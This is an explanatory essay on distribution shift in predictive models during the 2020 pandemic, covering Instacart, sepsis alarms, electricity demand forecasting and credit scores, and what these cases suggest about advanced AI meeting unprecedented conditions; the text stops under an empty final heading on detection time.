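# What the model failures of 2020 suggest about advanced AI in unprecedented conditions

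## What broke in 2020, and the argument drawn from it

A predictive model is a computer program that uses patterns in past cases to estimate an unknown quantity from known ones. By early 2020 shops, banks and hospitals relied on such models every day. Then the coronavirus pandemic changed what people bought, how they paid and what they fell ill with, and many of the models became less accurate within weeks because the new cases differed from those used to train them. This difference between training data and the data a model is used on is called *distribution shift*. Statisticians had known about it for decades, but the pandemic made it an urgent problem for many organisations at once. It also raised the question of how more capable AI systems will perform when, sooner or later, they are used in conditions with no precedent in their training.

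Instacart, a North American company whose shoppers pick and deliver groceries from other firms' stores, had one of the more visible failures. Its app has to indicate whether an item is likely to be on the shelf, which the company can only estimate. According to VentureBeat's *How Instacart remade its systems*, a model uses the time, the day of the week, details of the item and other inputs to predict whether a shopper will find the item. From mid-March 2020 its predictions were poor. Vanian (2020) reported in the Fortune article *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* that a measure of accuracy fell from 93% to 61% as customers emptied stores of toilet paper, wipes, eggs and cheese.

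It is not quite clear what the 93% and 61% figures measure. Vanian describes "a metric used to evaluate how many items are found", which could mean the share of predictions that came true or the share of ordered items that were found. In Instacart's *Building an Essential Service During a Pandemic*, Mark Schaaf, the company's technology chief, reported a drop of nearly 30% in ordered items being found at the beginning of March. The similar size of the drop suggests that Vanian's figure at least partly reflects empty shelves. Empty shelves don't necessarily mean bad predictions, since a customer can order flour even when the model has correctly marked it as doubtful. But Instacart conceded in a later post that its model of the time "struggled to keep pace" and that the gap between predicted and actual availability grew. The predictions therefore did get worse, though nobody outside the company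 can tell from the 61% by how much. The claim in BloombergQuint's *Instacart’s Frantic Dash from Grocery App to Essential Service* that the models "proved useless" is stronger than the published numbers support.

The way Instacart repaired the model suggests why it failed. The company had been fitting it to several weeks of shoppers' reports (30 days, by Schaaf's account). It cut this to ten days or fewer, sometimes three, and began refreshing the predictions every hour. Sharath Rao, its machine-learning director, told Vanian that the company was accepting less data in return for fresher data. By June the metric had risen back to about 85%.

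### Why a model's accuracy holds only for similar cases

Engineers build a model of this kind from past cases, each pairing some inputs, x, with an outcome, y. At Instacart, x would be the item, the hour and the day, and y would be "found" or "not found". The engineers choose a formula with many adjustable numbers, and a computer tunes those numbers until the formula's output matches the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. A formula with enough adjustable numbers could simply reproduce the records it was tuned on, so engineers keep some records out of the tuning and measure accuracy on those.

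A score of 93% on the held-back records is good evidence that the formula works on new cases, but much weaker evidence that it works on new *kinds* of case, because the held-back records come from the same stores in the same months as the rest. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, note that developers often assume training, testing and use all draw on one distribution. This is called the "closed-world assumption".

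*Domain Shifts in Machine Learning Based Covid-19 Diagnosis From Blood Tests* compared two ways of testing a model that predicted which covid-19 patients would die. In the first, the researchers shuffled the patients at random and tested the model on each fifth of them in turn, after training it on the rest. In the second, they trained it on patients up to October and tested it on those from November and December. The model scored lower on the second test, by more than chance would easily explain, although the disease was the same and only a few weeks separated the two groups. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, warns that testing on held-back data from the same source almost always overstates performance in the real world.

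A little notation shows where things can go wrong. Write f(x) for the model's prediction and L for the penalty when it predicts f(x) and the outcome is y. Then

average error = sum over all x and y of L(f(x), y) × p(y|x) × p(x)

where p(x) is how often the inputs x occur, and p(y|x) is how likely the outcome y is once x has occurred. Testing estimates this sum for the p(x) and the p(y|x) that held while the records were piling up. Either one can change afterwards while f stays exactly as it was.

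In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the probability of each outcome given the inputs, p(y|x), stays the same. Andonov, Ulm and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms*, offer a pandemic example from a Munich university hospital, where surgical patients in April and May 2020 were older, sicker and more often emergencies than before. They fitted a model to earlier records to predict which patients would die around the time of an operation. On the spring patients, the chance that it ranked someone who died as higher risk than someone who survived fell from 95.1% to 91.4%, and a second score, better suited to rare outcomes, roughly halved. Only 22 of those 2,251 patients died, so the margins of error are wide. The study was also retrospective, and although it shows that the mix of patients changed,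 it doesn't quite show that the risk for each kind of patient stayed the same, as covariate shift requires.

A change in the mix of cases can have little effect on a model's overall accuracy. In the Munich data, emergencies rose from 18.0% to 22.8% of admissions. Suppose, with invented accuracies, that a model is right about 80% of emergencies and 95% of other admissions. Its overall accuracy would fall from 92.3% to 91.6%, which few people would notice. Covariate shift does serious damage when many of the new inputs fall in ranges with few or no old records, because the model is extrapolating there and nobody has checked the results.

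*Concept shift* is a change in p(y|x), the relation between inputs and outcomes, even if the inputs look the same. An example is the alarm made by Epic Systems, a medical-records company, for sepsis, a life-threatening complication of infection. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) report in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the University of Michigan's hospital switched it off in April 2020 because the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, and the alarm kept going off. A fever looked the same on the chart as before, but it had become a less reliable sign of sepsis.

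Real episodes seldom fit one definition. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, found that the share of patients who set off a sepsis model's alarm on a given day rose from 9% to 21% around the arrival of covid-19. They did not check how many of the alerts were right, and they point out that hospitals had cancelled planned surgery, so the patients on the wards were sicker on average. Part of the rise may therefore reflect covariate shift, or may not be error at all. Instacart probably had both kinds of shift at once, because customers bought different goods and the same pack of toilet paper on the same weekday became less likely to be in stock.

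The right fix depends on the type of shift. Under covariate shift, the old records are still accurate but appear in the wrong proportions. After a concept shift, a model trained on them learns a relation that no longer exists, which is why Instacart was better off discarding most of its records.

### Lessons people drew from the pandemic

Journalists and policy researchers began to generalise almost immediately. In May 2020, Heaven's MIT Technology Review article, *Our Weird Behavior During the Pandemic is Messing with AI Models* (2020), described problems in stock management, advertising and fraud detection, and stressed the need for people to step in. Accounts of how serious the problems were varied. The Benton Institute's abstract of the article includes both a consultancy's claim that "automation is in tailspin" and accounts of systems that were just about getting by with occasional manual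 corrections.

A week later, an essay from the World Economic Forum (2020) concluded more broadly that AI systems "do not handle novel situations well", and recommended that experts in each subject check how the crisis had affected the systems in their field. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, wrote during the crisis that the failures had a common cause, which was that "a previously reliable signal became unreliable". Machine-learning systems cope poorly with such changes, and CSET was more worried that they are also poor at detecting them. It expected most trouble where an adversary is trying to fool the model or a familiar relationship suddenly breaks, and least where fresh data keep arriving and no single decision carries high stakes, as in speech recognition and web search.

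New America's *Algorithms Couldn't Predict How the Pandemic Would Affect Our Lives* (2022), by two hospital employees, adds cases where algorithms failed without anyone realising, and urges owners of older algorithms to re-check and retrain them. It also describes an algorithm used by Greek border officials that was four times as accurate as random testing at finding infected travellers without symptoms. That algorithm coped because it kept learning from new test results during the crisis.

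These inferences all concern the software of the day. Some discussions of AI risk instead compare governments' handling of the virus with their likely handling of AI. If AI advances gradually, governments will have earlier mishaps to learn from, warning signs, and time to agree that there is a problem. They had the same advantages with covid-19, including the earlier SARS outbreak and the weeks when the new epidemic was still mostly in China, but many made little use of them. The comparison is imperfect, because governments had about two months in early 2020 but might have years if AI advances gradually, and because developers can hold back a dangerous system, which wasn't possible with the virus. It is relevant to how people respond once a failure is visible, but not to how models behave outside their training.

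### From forecasting software to advanced AI

To get from Instacart to advanced AI takes several steps, and they are easier to examine one at a time:

1. The models of 2020 failed because conditions left the range of their training.
2. Advanced AI systems also learn from a finite record, and in use they will meet conditions outside it.
3. Greater generality does not remove that dependence on the record.
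4. What limited the damage in 2020 may be missing next time.

The conclusion is that capable systems may fail later and less visibly, and do more harm when they fail. A system with a broad record can handle small surprises and fails only under large ones. By then people may have come to trust it and given it more to do, so the harm would be greater. The failure may also be harder to notice, because it need not coincide with a famous emergency or produce visible errors. How likely this is depends on how strong each step of the argument is.

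The timing of Instacart's failure and the fix for it both suggest that its model failed because conditions in 2020 left the range of its training. But a model may work nearly as well as before when its inputs shift, and one that fails in a crisis may have been poor all along, as the sepsis alarm was. *From Algorithm to Bedside* describes an outside check in which the alarm missed two thirds of patients with sepsis, and Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* shows that the patients in that check dated from 2018 and 2019.

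One model that held up is the risk score that the US veterans' health service computes for more than five million people. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) found that many of its inputs changed sharply during the pandemic, especially counts of visits and hospital stays. Yet among the tenth of patients with the highest scores, the share who died or entered hospital within 90 days fell only from 15.7% for the 2019 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores. It had been 18.3% for the 2016 scores. The decline was no smaller when the researchers rebuilt the score without the inputs that had changed, so the change in inputs does not explain it well.

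In a survey of 26 banks in August 2020, around 35%, a substantial minority, reported that the pandemic had hurt the performance of their machine-learning models, according to the Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021). The survey did not establish how much performance suffered. Conditions outside a model's training range therefore raise its risk of failure, but by an amount that varies a great deal from model to model.

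Advanced systems learn from a finite record, and there is reason to expect them to meet situations outside it more often than Instacart's model did. Hodge and colleagues observe that as systems gain autonomy, the places where people use them become less predictable. They give the example of a car's traffic-sign reader. A Chinese sign is outside what a European car was designed for, but even a rare European sign may be missing in effect, because the training images contained too few examples or the training procedure failed to pick it up. A system can therefore meet inputs that its training did not adequately cover even if the world has not changed. Still, people also learn from a finite record and cope with a good deal of novelty, so finiteness alone predicts little about how often or how badly a system will fail.

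The step about generality has the least support from 2020. The failures reported that year came from models built for a single task, whereas a *general model*, such as one of today's large language models, is trained on many kinds of data and applied to tasks it was not fitted to. Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020), in *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*, a fuller account of the bank survey, note that traditional statistical models also needed recalibrating. Dependence on the past is therefore not limited to one technique, which is some reason to expect it to persist when techniques change again. But a broad enough record may contain close parallels to nearly everything that happens, including earlier epidemics, panics and shortages, so an event far outside a grocery model's range could be well within a general model's. Trials of general forecasting models on sudden breaks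 can test this, unlike the 2020 cases.

Circumstances did much to limit the damage. Everyone knew about the pandemic. Instacart's shoppers reported every missing item, so the company could immediately compare its predictions with what was on the shelves. In Michigan the nurses complained, and the hospital paused the sepsis alerts between three and four weeks after admitting its first covid-19 patient, according to Wong and colleagues, several of whom worked there. (New America says the problem came to light "months into the pandemic", which is hard to reconcile with that.) Even then, some errors were hard to notice. New America reports that a model for identifying the sickest cancer patients became 30% less likely to identify someone who needed a conversation about end-of-life care, and nothing alerts staff to a patient who is missed. The best reply to this step is that operators have since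 learned to look for shifts, and that a more capable system might itself notice and report that something had changed, which no grocery model could do.

### What a single episode can support

The model failures of 2020 all came from the same shock, so they are not independent trials and cannot show how often AI systems fail in new conditions. The sample also included none of the advanced AI systems that the conclusion is about. The argument is therefore an analogy. A feature of the older systems led to trouble, and the new systems share that feature, so they may run into similar trouble.

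An analogy of this sort is good when the two cases share the feature that did the damage and no difference between them cancels its effect. This one meets the first condition fairly well. The sum for average error above holds for any f, including a language model or a grocery model, and a test on old cases estimates it only for old conditions. But only the lack of a guarantee is certain to carry over, and a system without one may still perform well, as the veterans' risk score more or less did.

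The differences are harder to judge. The inputs VentureBeat lists for Instacart's model are the hour, the weekday and the details of the item, none of which could have conveyed news of a lockdown. A language model that can search the web may read about a lockdown on the day it begins. That ability might cancel much of the effect of a sudden shift, at least if somebody has written about it. Another difference increases the risk, because Instacart's model only made predictions, while many newer systems take actions, which can be harder to undo.

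More pandemic cases involving single-purpose models would add little, since they would repeat the same shock with the same kind of system. Breaks with other causes would help more, as would cases in which nobody was monitoring the model. The most useful comparison would test a general model and a single-purpose model on the same break, with no trace of it in either model's training data, and record how fast each model's errors grew and whether either gave any warning.

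## Why the 2020 failures were noticed and repaired quickly

Five circumstances helped keep many of the 2020 failures short. The change was sudden, so errors jumped within days. Everyone knew the cause. Operators learned the true outcomes within hours or days of each prediction. People who knew the work could correct the models or manage without them. The pandemic also reached some places earlier than others, so the later ones could learn from the earlier ones. All five circumstances occurred together in much of the world, but a future failure might come with only some of them, so it matters how much each one contributed.

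Electricity forecasting is a good case for studying why the 2020 failures were noticed and repaired quickly. Grid operators can store very little power, so they must match generation to demand almost exactly. They therefore forecast demand every day and then meter it. Much of this data is public, and researchers have used it to test how forecasts for spring 2020 would have performed with different repairs and amounts of information.

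### The French forecast

Électricité de France, the country's main supplier, forecasts demand chiefly with a *generalized additive model*. Three of its researchers, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, describe how such a model failed and how they repaired it. An additive model estimates a separate effect for each input and adds the effects together. Slightly simplified, theirs was

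demand = weekday level + a × (demand yesterday) + b × (demand a week ago) + f₁(time of year) + f₂(temperature) + … + error

Each f is a smooth curve fitted to past records. The number a differs between days of the week because demand normally rises from Sunday to Monday and falls from Friday to Saturday. The researchers fitted 48 of these models, one for each half-hour of the day, to records from 2012 to August 2019.

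Models of this type usually miss French demand by about 1%. In the first few weeks of lockdown the error was around 5%, and experts had to correct the forecasts by hand. The model kept overestimating demand because it had no input for the closure of shops and offices. The previous day's demand reflected the closures indirectly, but the model still used the pre-lockdown weekly pattern to predict the next day from it, so on Mondays it added most of the usual jump from Sunday.

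### Two repairs

One repair used a *Kalman filter*, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity through noisy measurements. Obst and colleagues kept the shape of every fitted effect and gave each one an adjustable multiplier. That left about ten numbers to re-estimate, few enough to learn from a few days of data. After each new observation, the filter makes a correction:

new multipliers = old multipliers + gain × (actual demand − forecast demand)

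The gain sets how far one error moves the multipliers. It is large when the multipliers are uncertain and shrinks as evidence accumulates, so after a long stable period a week of bad forecasts changes them very little. Engineers can keep the gain from shrinking to nothing by assuming that the multipliers always drift slightly. They can also raise the uncertainty sharply on a chosen date, so that the filter gives much more weight to new data from then on.

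The other repair, *fine-tuning*, adjusts all the old model's coefficients, including those that determine the shape of the curves. It starts from their old values and changes them in small steps that reduce the error on the lockdown days. The researchers stopped after 50 to 100 steps, because a few weeks of data are too little to build a new model but enough to adjust an old one. Almost all the change was in the coefficients on past demand. The coefficient linking Monday's demand to Sunday's fell, and the one linking Saturday's to Friday's rose, as one would expect when every day resembled a Saturday.

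Obst and colleagues also tried a correction based on data from Italy, which locked down a week before France. They fine-tuned a similar model on the Italian data, measured how much its coefficients changed, and applied the same changes to the French model, scaled for the difference in demand between the two countries. The table gives the average percentage errors they report for each method.

| Method | 1 Sept 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April 2020 | 16 April to 7 June 2020 |
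|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Kalman filter, constant multipliers | 1.38% | 4.81% | 2.85% |
| The same, given the lockdown date | – | 2.79% | 1.59% |
| Kalman filter, drifting multipliers | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| The same, given the lockdown date | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Fine-tuning on French data | – | 2.78% | 1.80% |
| Italian correction alone | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
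| Italian correction, then fine-tuning | – | 2.81% | 1.72% |
| Weighted blend of forecasts | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

The best single repairs removed a little over 40% of the error in the first month, which left it at about twice the normal level. By late spring they had brought it close to normal. The blend did better than any single repair in the first month, partly because it included a version of the old model that treated every day as a Saturday. On its own, that version had an error of 6.09%, worse than no repair, but it predicted too little demand while the others predicted too much, so the errors partly cancelled.

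These results somewhat overstate how well the methods would have worked at the time. The researchers ran the tests afterwards, used recorded temperatures instead of weather forecasts, and chose their methods knowing what had happened. The table therefore shows how quickly a repair could have worked, but in the first weeks the company relied on its experts.

### What the date, the meter and Italy contributed

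Comparing the rows with and without the lockdown date shows roughly how much it helped to know when the break happened. In the first month, including the date lowered the drifting filter's error from 3.66% to 2.73% and the constant filter's from 4.81% to 2.79%. The date was available only because the change was abrupt and public. A slow change has no date to enter, and when an abrupt change has no known cause, engineers must infer its date from the errors.

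Sudden changes are easier to notice than slow ones but harder to track automatically. A filter with drifting multipliers can follow a slow change without help, and before the lockdown it was slightly more accurate than the unrepaired model.

A later competition tested how well forecasters could do when they knew less about the cause. The organisers asked for day-ahead forecasts of electricity demand in early 2021 for an unnamed place and banned outside data, so entrants could not look up the local restrictions. *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition* (de Vilmarest and Goude, 2021) describes the winning entry. One component, a simple linear model, had an average error of 22.8 megawatts when left unadapted. A Kalman filter with drifting multipliers cut this to 14.9, and marking a break in March 2020 cut it to 13.6. A newer method, which estimates from the data how fast the multipliers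 are changing, reached 11.5 without a specified break date.

So knowing the date of the break is not essential if outcomes keep arriving. But the competition took place ten months after the break, when the methods had months of pandemic data to learn from, and the published figures come from an improved version of the newer method. They provide little evidence about the first days of a crisis, when knowing the date helped most in France. Marking the break did not always help, either. When the multipliers were otherwise constant, it raised the error of a small neural network from 22.9 to 35.4 megawatts.

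All of these repairs need outcomes to arrive promptly. The Kalman correction uses the difference between actual and forecast demand, and fine-tuning needs the same comparison. If French meter readings had arrived a month late, neither method could have started on French data before mid-April, and the first month's error would have stayed near 5% unless people corrected it. The outcomes of many predictions take much longer than a month to arrive.

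Italy's experience could help before any French lockdown data existed, but the benefit was brief. On the first two days, the Italian correction reduced the root-mean-square error (a measure of typical error that gives large misses more weight) from 3,005 megawatts to 1,984. The Kalman filter that had the date, but hardly any lockdown data yet, reduced it only to 2,674. Then Italian demand recovered faster than French demand, and between mid-April and June the model with the Italian correction had almost double the error of the unrepaired model. Over the first month, fine-tuning with the Italian head start was no better than fine-tuning without it.

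American utilities also looked to Italy. Power Magazine's *Electricity Demand Decreases Due to Coronavirus Lockdowns* describes a report of 27 March 2020 by the Electric Power Research Institute, which found the Italian data the most informative because Italy had begun to lock down some ten days before the United States. Italian peak demand and energy use had fallen by 10% to 21%, while the shape of the daily curve was largely unchanged. The data gave a useful warning of how far demand could fall, but were a poor guide to the timing of demand during the day, because the curve did change shape in parts of the United States. *Operating the Power Grid During a Pandemic* (Chen, Bryson and colleagues, 2022) reports that PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, found that the morning peak of 17 to 19 March came one to two hours later than its models typically predicted, and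 that both daily peaks were about 5% lower than expected.

### California and Germany

Recovery was slower in some places than the French tests might suggest. *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Chen, Yang and Zhang, 2020) compared the day-ahead forecasts that grid operators published in April 2019 and April 2020. California's forecasts were too high by 1.28% in 2019 and by 5.39% in 2020, when Californians had largely stayed at home for over a month. The forecasts were still less accurate than a year earlier, even though operators could check them within a day, knew why demand had changed and had already adjusted them by hand.

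Germany's forecasts were on average 3.51% too low in April 2019 and 2.49% too high in April 2020. The average error was therefore smaller during the pandemic, even though the forecasts had moved by six percentage points relative to actual demand, compared with about four in California. The fall in demand had cancelled the earlier underestimate and then produced an overestimate.

Chen, Yang and Zhang describe the errors of both operators as significantly larger in April 2020, but someone who tracked only the size of the average error would have concluded that the German forecast had improved. Overestimates and underestimates cancel in that average, so it can shrink while individual forecasts get worse. Getting outcomes quickly helps only if someone compares them with the forecasts in a way that reveals the change.

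### Why retraining cannot replace a missing input

Retraining models on recent data, the most obvious response to a changed world, did almost nothing to improve forecasts of electricity demand in New York City, but adding mobility data helped. In *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems*, Ruan, Yu and colleagues (2021) tested a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs were the calendar, the weather and previous demand. Its error was 2.84% from January to 21 March 2020 and 8.20% from then until the end of June. Retraining it on new observations left the error at 8.20%. Adding a correction based on the previous day's mobility data, which use phone locations to show how much people are moving around, lowered it to 6.15%. A neural network's error was 8.63% before retraining, 8.73% after it and 5.25% with mobility data.

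The reason is easiest to see with the notation of the previous section. Let x stand for the inputs the model has and z for something it lacks, here the share of people staying at home. The relation between x and demand y is then an average over the possible values of z:

p(y|x) = sum over all z of p(y|x, z) × p(z|x)

Before 2020, z hardly varied, so leaving it out did little harm. When z changed, p(y|x) changed with it. This is a concept shift to anyone who sees only x and y, even if people who stay at home use electricity just as they always did. Retraining estimates a new p(y|x), but the result is again an average, now over the values of z in the recent data.

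Suppose, with invented numbers, that demand is 80 on a mild Tuesday when the city is closed and 100 on an otherwise identical Tuesday after it reopens. A model without z must give both days the same forecast, because its inputs are the same on both. If the two kinds of day are equally common, its best compromise is 90, which is wrong by 10 each time. More data of the same kind will not reduce this error.

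France managed without a new input because yesterday's demand was a partial substitute for z. A city that was closed yesterday is probably closed today, so yesterday's low demand helps predict today's. This works as long as z changes more slowly than the model updates. It works less well when restrictions start and stop, or when a model relearns too many things at once from too little data.

Both problems may have affected the wider comparison by Chen, Yang and Zhang. They trained one neural network on data from 2018 and 2019 and another, of the same design, on less than eleven weeks of data from 2020, then tested both on the first half of May. The 2020 network was more accurate in only five of the twelve American and European regions. In Boston its error was 15.26%, against 6.55% for the older network. It also did much worse in the second test week than in the first, a sign that it had overfitted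 its short training period. But a network trained on the same weeks with mobility data added beat both others in all twelve regions, so lack of data cannot be the whole explanation.

The New York result is less clear-cut because the researchers fitted their correction to the model's errors during the pandemic, and that step alone may account for some of the gain. For the random forest, a correction based on electricity prices did nearly as well as one based on mobility data, with an error of 6.58%. One based on confirmed covid-19 cases made the forecast worse, with an error of 8.93%, so the choice of input mattered. Zimmermann and Ziel (2024), in *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models*, studied forecasts made weeks to a year ahead for 24 European countries and also found that information about lockdowns improved accuracy during the pandemic.

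The publicly known cause helped most in choosing a new input. A run of forecast errors shows that something has changed, but not that phone-location data would help. Researchers looked for mobility data because everyone knew that people were staying at home, and Apple and Google were already publishing it in response to the pandemic. But a model can learn to use a new input only from examples in which it varies, and records from before 2020 contained no lockdowns. Chen and colleagues therefore trained networks for several regions together, since the regions had closed and reopened to different degrees and at different times. This lowered the error further in all twelve. Data from other regions helped by adding variety, whether or not the pandemic had reached those regions first.

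### People who could take over

The French experts could improve on their model because they knew something its inputs left out. When people have only the same numbers as the model, their corrections may add nothing. During the 2021 competition, de Vilmarest and Goude kept changing their method by hand in response to the latest results, and one day they relied entirely on the model that had done best over the previous week. Their average error was 10.84 megawatts, but it would have been 10.51 if they had kept their original method. The difference is small and they still won, but they concluded that they should have trusted the automatic blend.

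Staff who can take over are also scarce. *Operating the Power Grid During a Pandemic* explains that control-room operators are so specialised that grid companies could not easily replace any who fell ill. PJM turned its training simulator into a third control room and isolated a group of dispatchers there for 11 weeks in 2020, so that it would always have a full shift. Some other grid companies brought back former control-room staff from other departments. Human backup was available in 2020 because these companies already employed people with the right skills and took expensive measures to protect them.

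### The sepsis alert

Hospitals had no equivalent of an electricity meter to check their models against. The sepsis alarm described in the previous section gives each patient a score and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Wong and colleagues counted its alerts at 24 hospitals in four American health systems, comparing the week that began three weeks before each system's first covid-19 case with the week that began three weeks after it. The number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, while daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363.

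A hospital that tracked only the number of alerts could have missed the change at first. The count barely moved, from 921 alerts a day in the week of the first case to 911 the following week, because the hospitals were emptying as the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 11%. That share reached 15% a week later and 21% the week after that. A hospital that tracked the share would have had a warning about a week earlier.

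*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* reports that a committee in charge of clinical AI at the University of Michigan's hospital decided to act on the nurses' complaints. It acted without the kind of evidence that electricity companies had. Some of the additional alerts may have been correct, since Wong and colleagues note that more than a quarter of the patients admitted in the first covid-19 wave needed intensive care or died.

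The hospital still had reasonable grounds for switching the alarm off. Hospitals had designed their response to alerts around bacterial sepsis, and that response may not suit a covid-19 patient. Even correct alerts can overwhelm a busy ward, and Karandeep Singh, an author of both papers, says in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that even well-resourced hospitals can respond to only so many. Doctors and nurses could still look for sepsis themselves, so the hospital could do without the software. It could act despite slow and uncertain outcomes because it knew the cause and had staff available, but it switched the alarm off and did not repair the model.

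### Open-ended work

Another pandemic would also be sudden and publicly known, whatever software people were using. But an AI system that does open-ended work, such as running a company's purchasing or carrying out a research project over several weeks, will meet other changes that make no news. A supplier might quietly lower its standards, or the meaning of a database column might change. In those cases, nobody will know when the change began or which missing input to look for.

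Only part of the work would have prompt outcomes. Code passes or fails its tests within minutes, and it is soon clear whether a delivery has arrived. But a flawed research plan or long-term contract may look sound for months. There is also no single number, comparable to actual demand, to check it against, so even a person who suspects a problem may struggle to measure it. The repairs that worked in France would lack the data they need.

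Whether people could take over from an AI system depends on what their employer does beforehand. In 2020 the models supported staff who still knew how to do the job. An organisation that has delegated a whole job for years may no longer have such staff, and any who remain may have lost some skill or become less attentive. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* describes how overreliance on detection software in breast screening made radiologists worse at finding disease. A related problem arises when a driverless car has to hand control to a person at short notice.

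Learning from places hit earlier could work better for AI systems than it did for electricity grids. France had to scale and adapt the Italian correction, whereas a developer whose customers all use the same model could find a fault at one of them and fix it for everyone. This requires the first customer to notice and report the fault, and the change must not reach all the customers on the same day. Obst and colleagues could use Italy's experience because the Italian grid operator's demand data were available to them, but most records of what AI systems do inside companies are private.

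## Shifts that give no visible sign

Nobody needed a monitoring system to know that the spring of 2020 was unusual. Other distribution shifts, called *silent shifts*, appear neither in public events nor in the inputs that operators monitor.

Whether a shift is silent does not depend on its speed. A slow shift, such as the ageing of a bank's customers, can be obvious to anyone who compares this year's records with those of five years ago. A sudden shift can be silent, for example if fraudsters switch overnight to purchases that look like everyone else's. A silent shift also differs from an unreported one, which somebody has noticed but not passed on. Better reporting would reveal an unreported shift, but not one that nobody has noticed.

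Some of the failures of 2020 gave almost no visible sign, even though the pandemic was obvious to everyone. One was the model that began to miss very ill cancer patients. Another, on a much larger scale, involved American credit scores.

### Credit scores during the pandemic

A credit score ranks borrowers by how likely they are to fall behind on their debts. The Equifax Risk Score, for instance, estimates the chance that someone will be at least 90 days late with a payment within the next two years. In April 2020 American unemployment reached a record 14.8%, yet scores rose. *Credit Scores Since the COVID-19 Outbreak* (Kowalik, Liu and Wang, 2021) found that the average household score had been flat at about 712 until March and then rose by seven points in six months. Near the bottom of the range, the average rose by 16 points. A comparable change had taken three years after Lehman Brothers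 collapsed in 2008.

The usual explanation for the rise in credit scores is that relief programmes kept missed payments off borrowers' credit records. The CARES Act, the relief law of March 2020, let many homeowners pause their mortgage payments and required lenders to keep reporting those loans as "current". Goodman, Li and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Developments in the Credit Score Distribution over 2020* that such pauses largely drove the rise.

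Kowalik, Liu and Wang found that payment relief, the usual explanation for the rise in credit scores in 2020, explains the scores of particular borrowers better than it explains the average. They compared households that stopped paying their mortgage in March 2020, and still weren't paying in September, with households that paid throughout. The two groups' scores diverged by less than five points. Missing a first quarter of payments lowered a household's score by about one point in 2020, compared with 11 to 14 points in 2019, so scores barely reflected the missed payments. But the households that stopped paying made up less than 2% of the total, and without the protection the average would still have risen by 4.14 points between March and June, instead of 4.4. Lower use of credit-card limits was a bigger cause, accounting for roughly 30% to 45% of the increase. The study leaves out student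 loans, on which the government paused payments automatically, so it may understate the total effect of relief.

The same credit score came to imply more risk. Fox Business' *Loan delinquencies could be early sign of economic trouble* cites a finding that people who took out credit cards and personal loans in mid-2021 fell behind at the rate normally expected of borrowers with scores 25 points lower. According to CFPB's *Credit card delinquencies are higher than in 2019*, an analysis by the US consumer-finance regulator, about 8% of cards issued in 2016 were seriously overdue after about four years, while cards issued in 2021 reached that level in just over two. The scores still ranked borrowers usefully. When the regulator adjusted for where new cardholders ranked among all consumers, most of the difference disappeared. But a lender that kept its old cut-off score was accepting people from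 further down the ranking.

This shift was only partly hidden. The relief programmes were public, and lenders approved fewer applications from people with low scores early in the pandemic. In May 2021 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York warned that scores might have become less reliable, as Insurance Journal's *Fed Warns Credit Scores ‘May Lose Some Power’ After Covid* (2021) reported. The bank had found that homeowners who paused their payments gained 14 points on average, against seven for other borrowers. But a lender that looked only at scores would have thought its applicants were improving, and the defaults that could correct this impression took a year or two to build up. CFPB leaves open whether lenders misjudged the risk or took it knowingly.

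Even the defaults were hard to interpret when they came. *The Effects of Credit Score Migration* (Driscoll, Flagg and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the third quarter of 2023, borrowers with subprime (low) credit scores were behind on 15.2% of what they owed on car loans. If each borrower had kept their score from the end of 2019, the figure would have been 10.4%. The subprime group had shrunk from about 23% of people to 18% during the pandemic, and the debts left in it were worse on average. The overall rate of late payment was 3.5% either way.

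### Two worlds with the same inputs

A lender could not have avoided the problem by monitoring only its model's inputs, however closely. Suppose, as a simplified example, that the model's one input, x, is a credit score, and that half of all applicants score 600 and half score 700. In world A, 20% of applicants who score 600 and 5% of those who score 700 will default. In world B, 40% and 10% will. The distribution of inputs, p(x), is the same in both worlds, but the relation between inputs and outcomes, p(y|x), differs.

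A monitor of inputs is a rule that takes a list of recent scores and either raises an alarm or stays quiet. Every possible list of scores is exactly as likely in world B as in world A. Therefore

P(alarm in world B) = P(alarm in world A)

If engineers set the monitor to give a false alarm 5% of the time in world A, it will also raise an alarm 5% of the time in world B, which is no better than chance. More data and better statistics cannot help, because the scores contain no information about which world they came from. The same holds for anything a computer calculates from the inputs alone, including the model's predictions, its confidence in them and the activity inside the network.

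Silent shifts may not be common, since real changes usually leave traces somewhere. A lender that also tracked job losses, for example, might detect a shift that doesn't appear in its other data. Whether a shift is silent therefore depends on what the operator monitors. But no set of inputs covers every factor that could change, so at some point the operator has to compare predictions with outcomes.

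Cases with unknown outcomes can still make such a comparison more sensitive. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) describes simulations in which the relation between inputs and outcomes changed but the distribution of inputs did not. A test on labelled cases was considerably more likely to detect the change when it also used predicted outcomes for unlabelled cases.

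### How long detection takes

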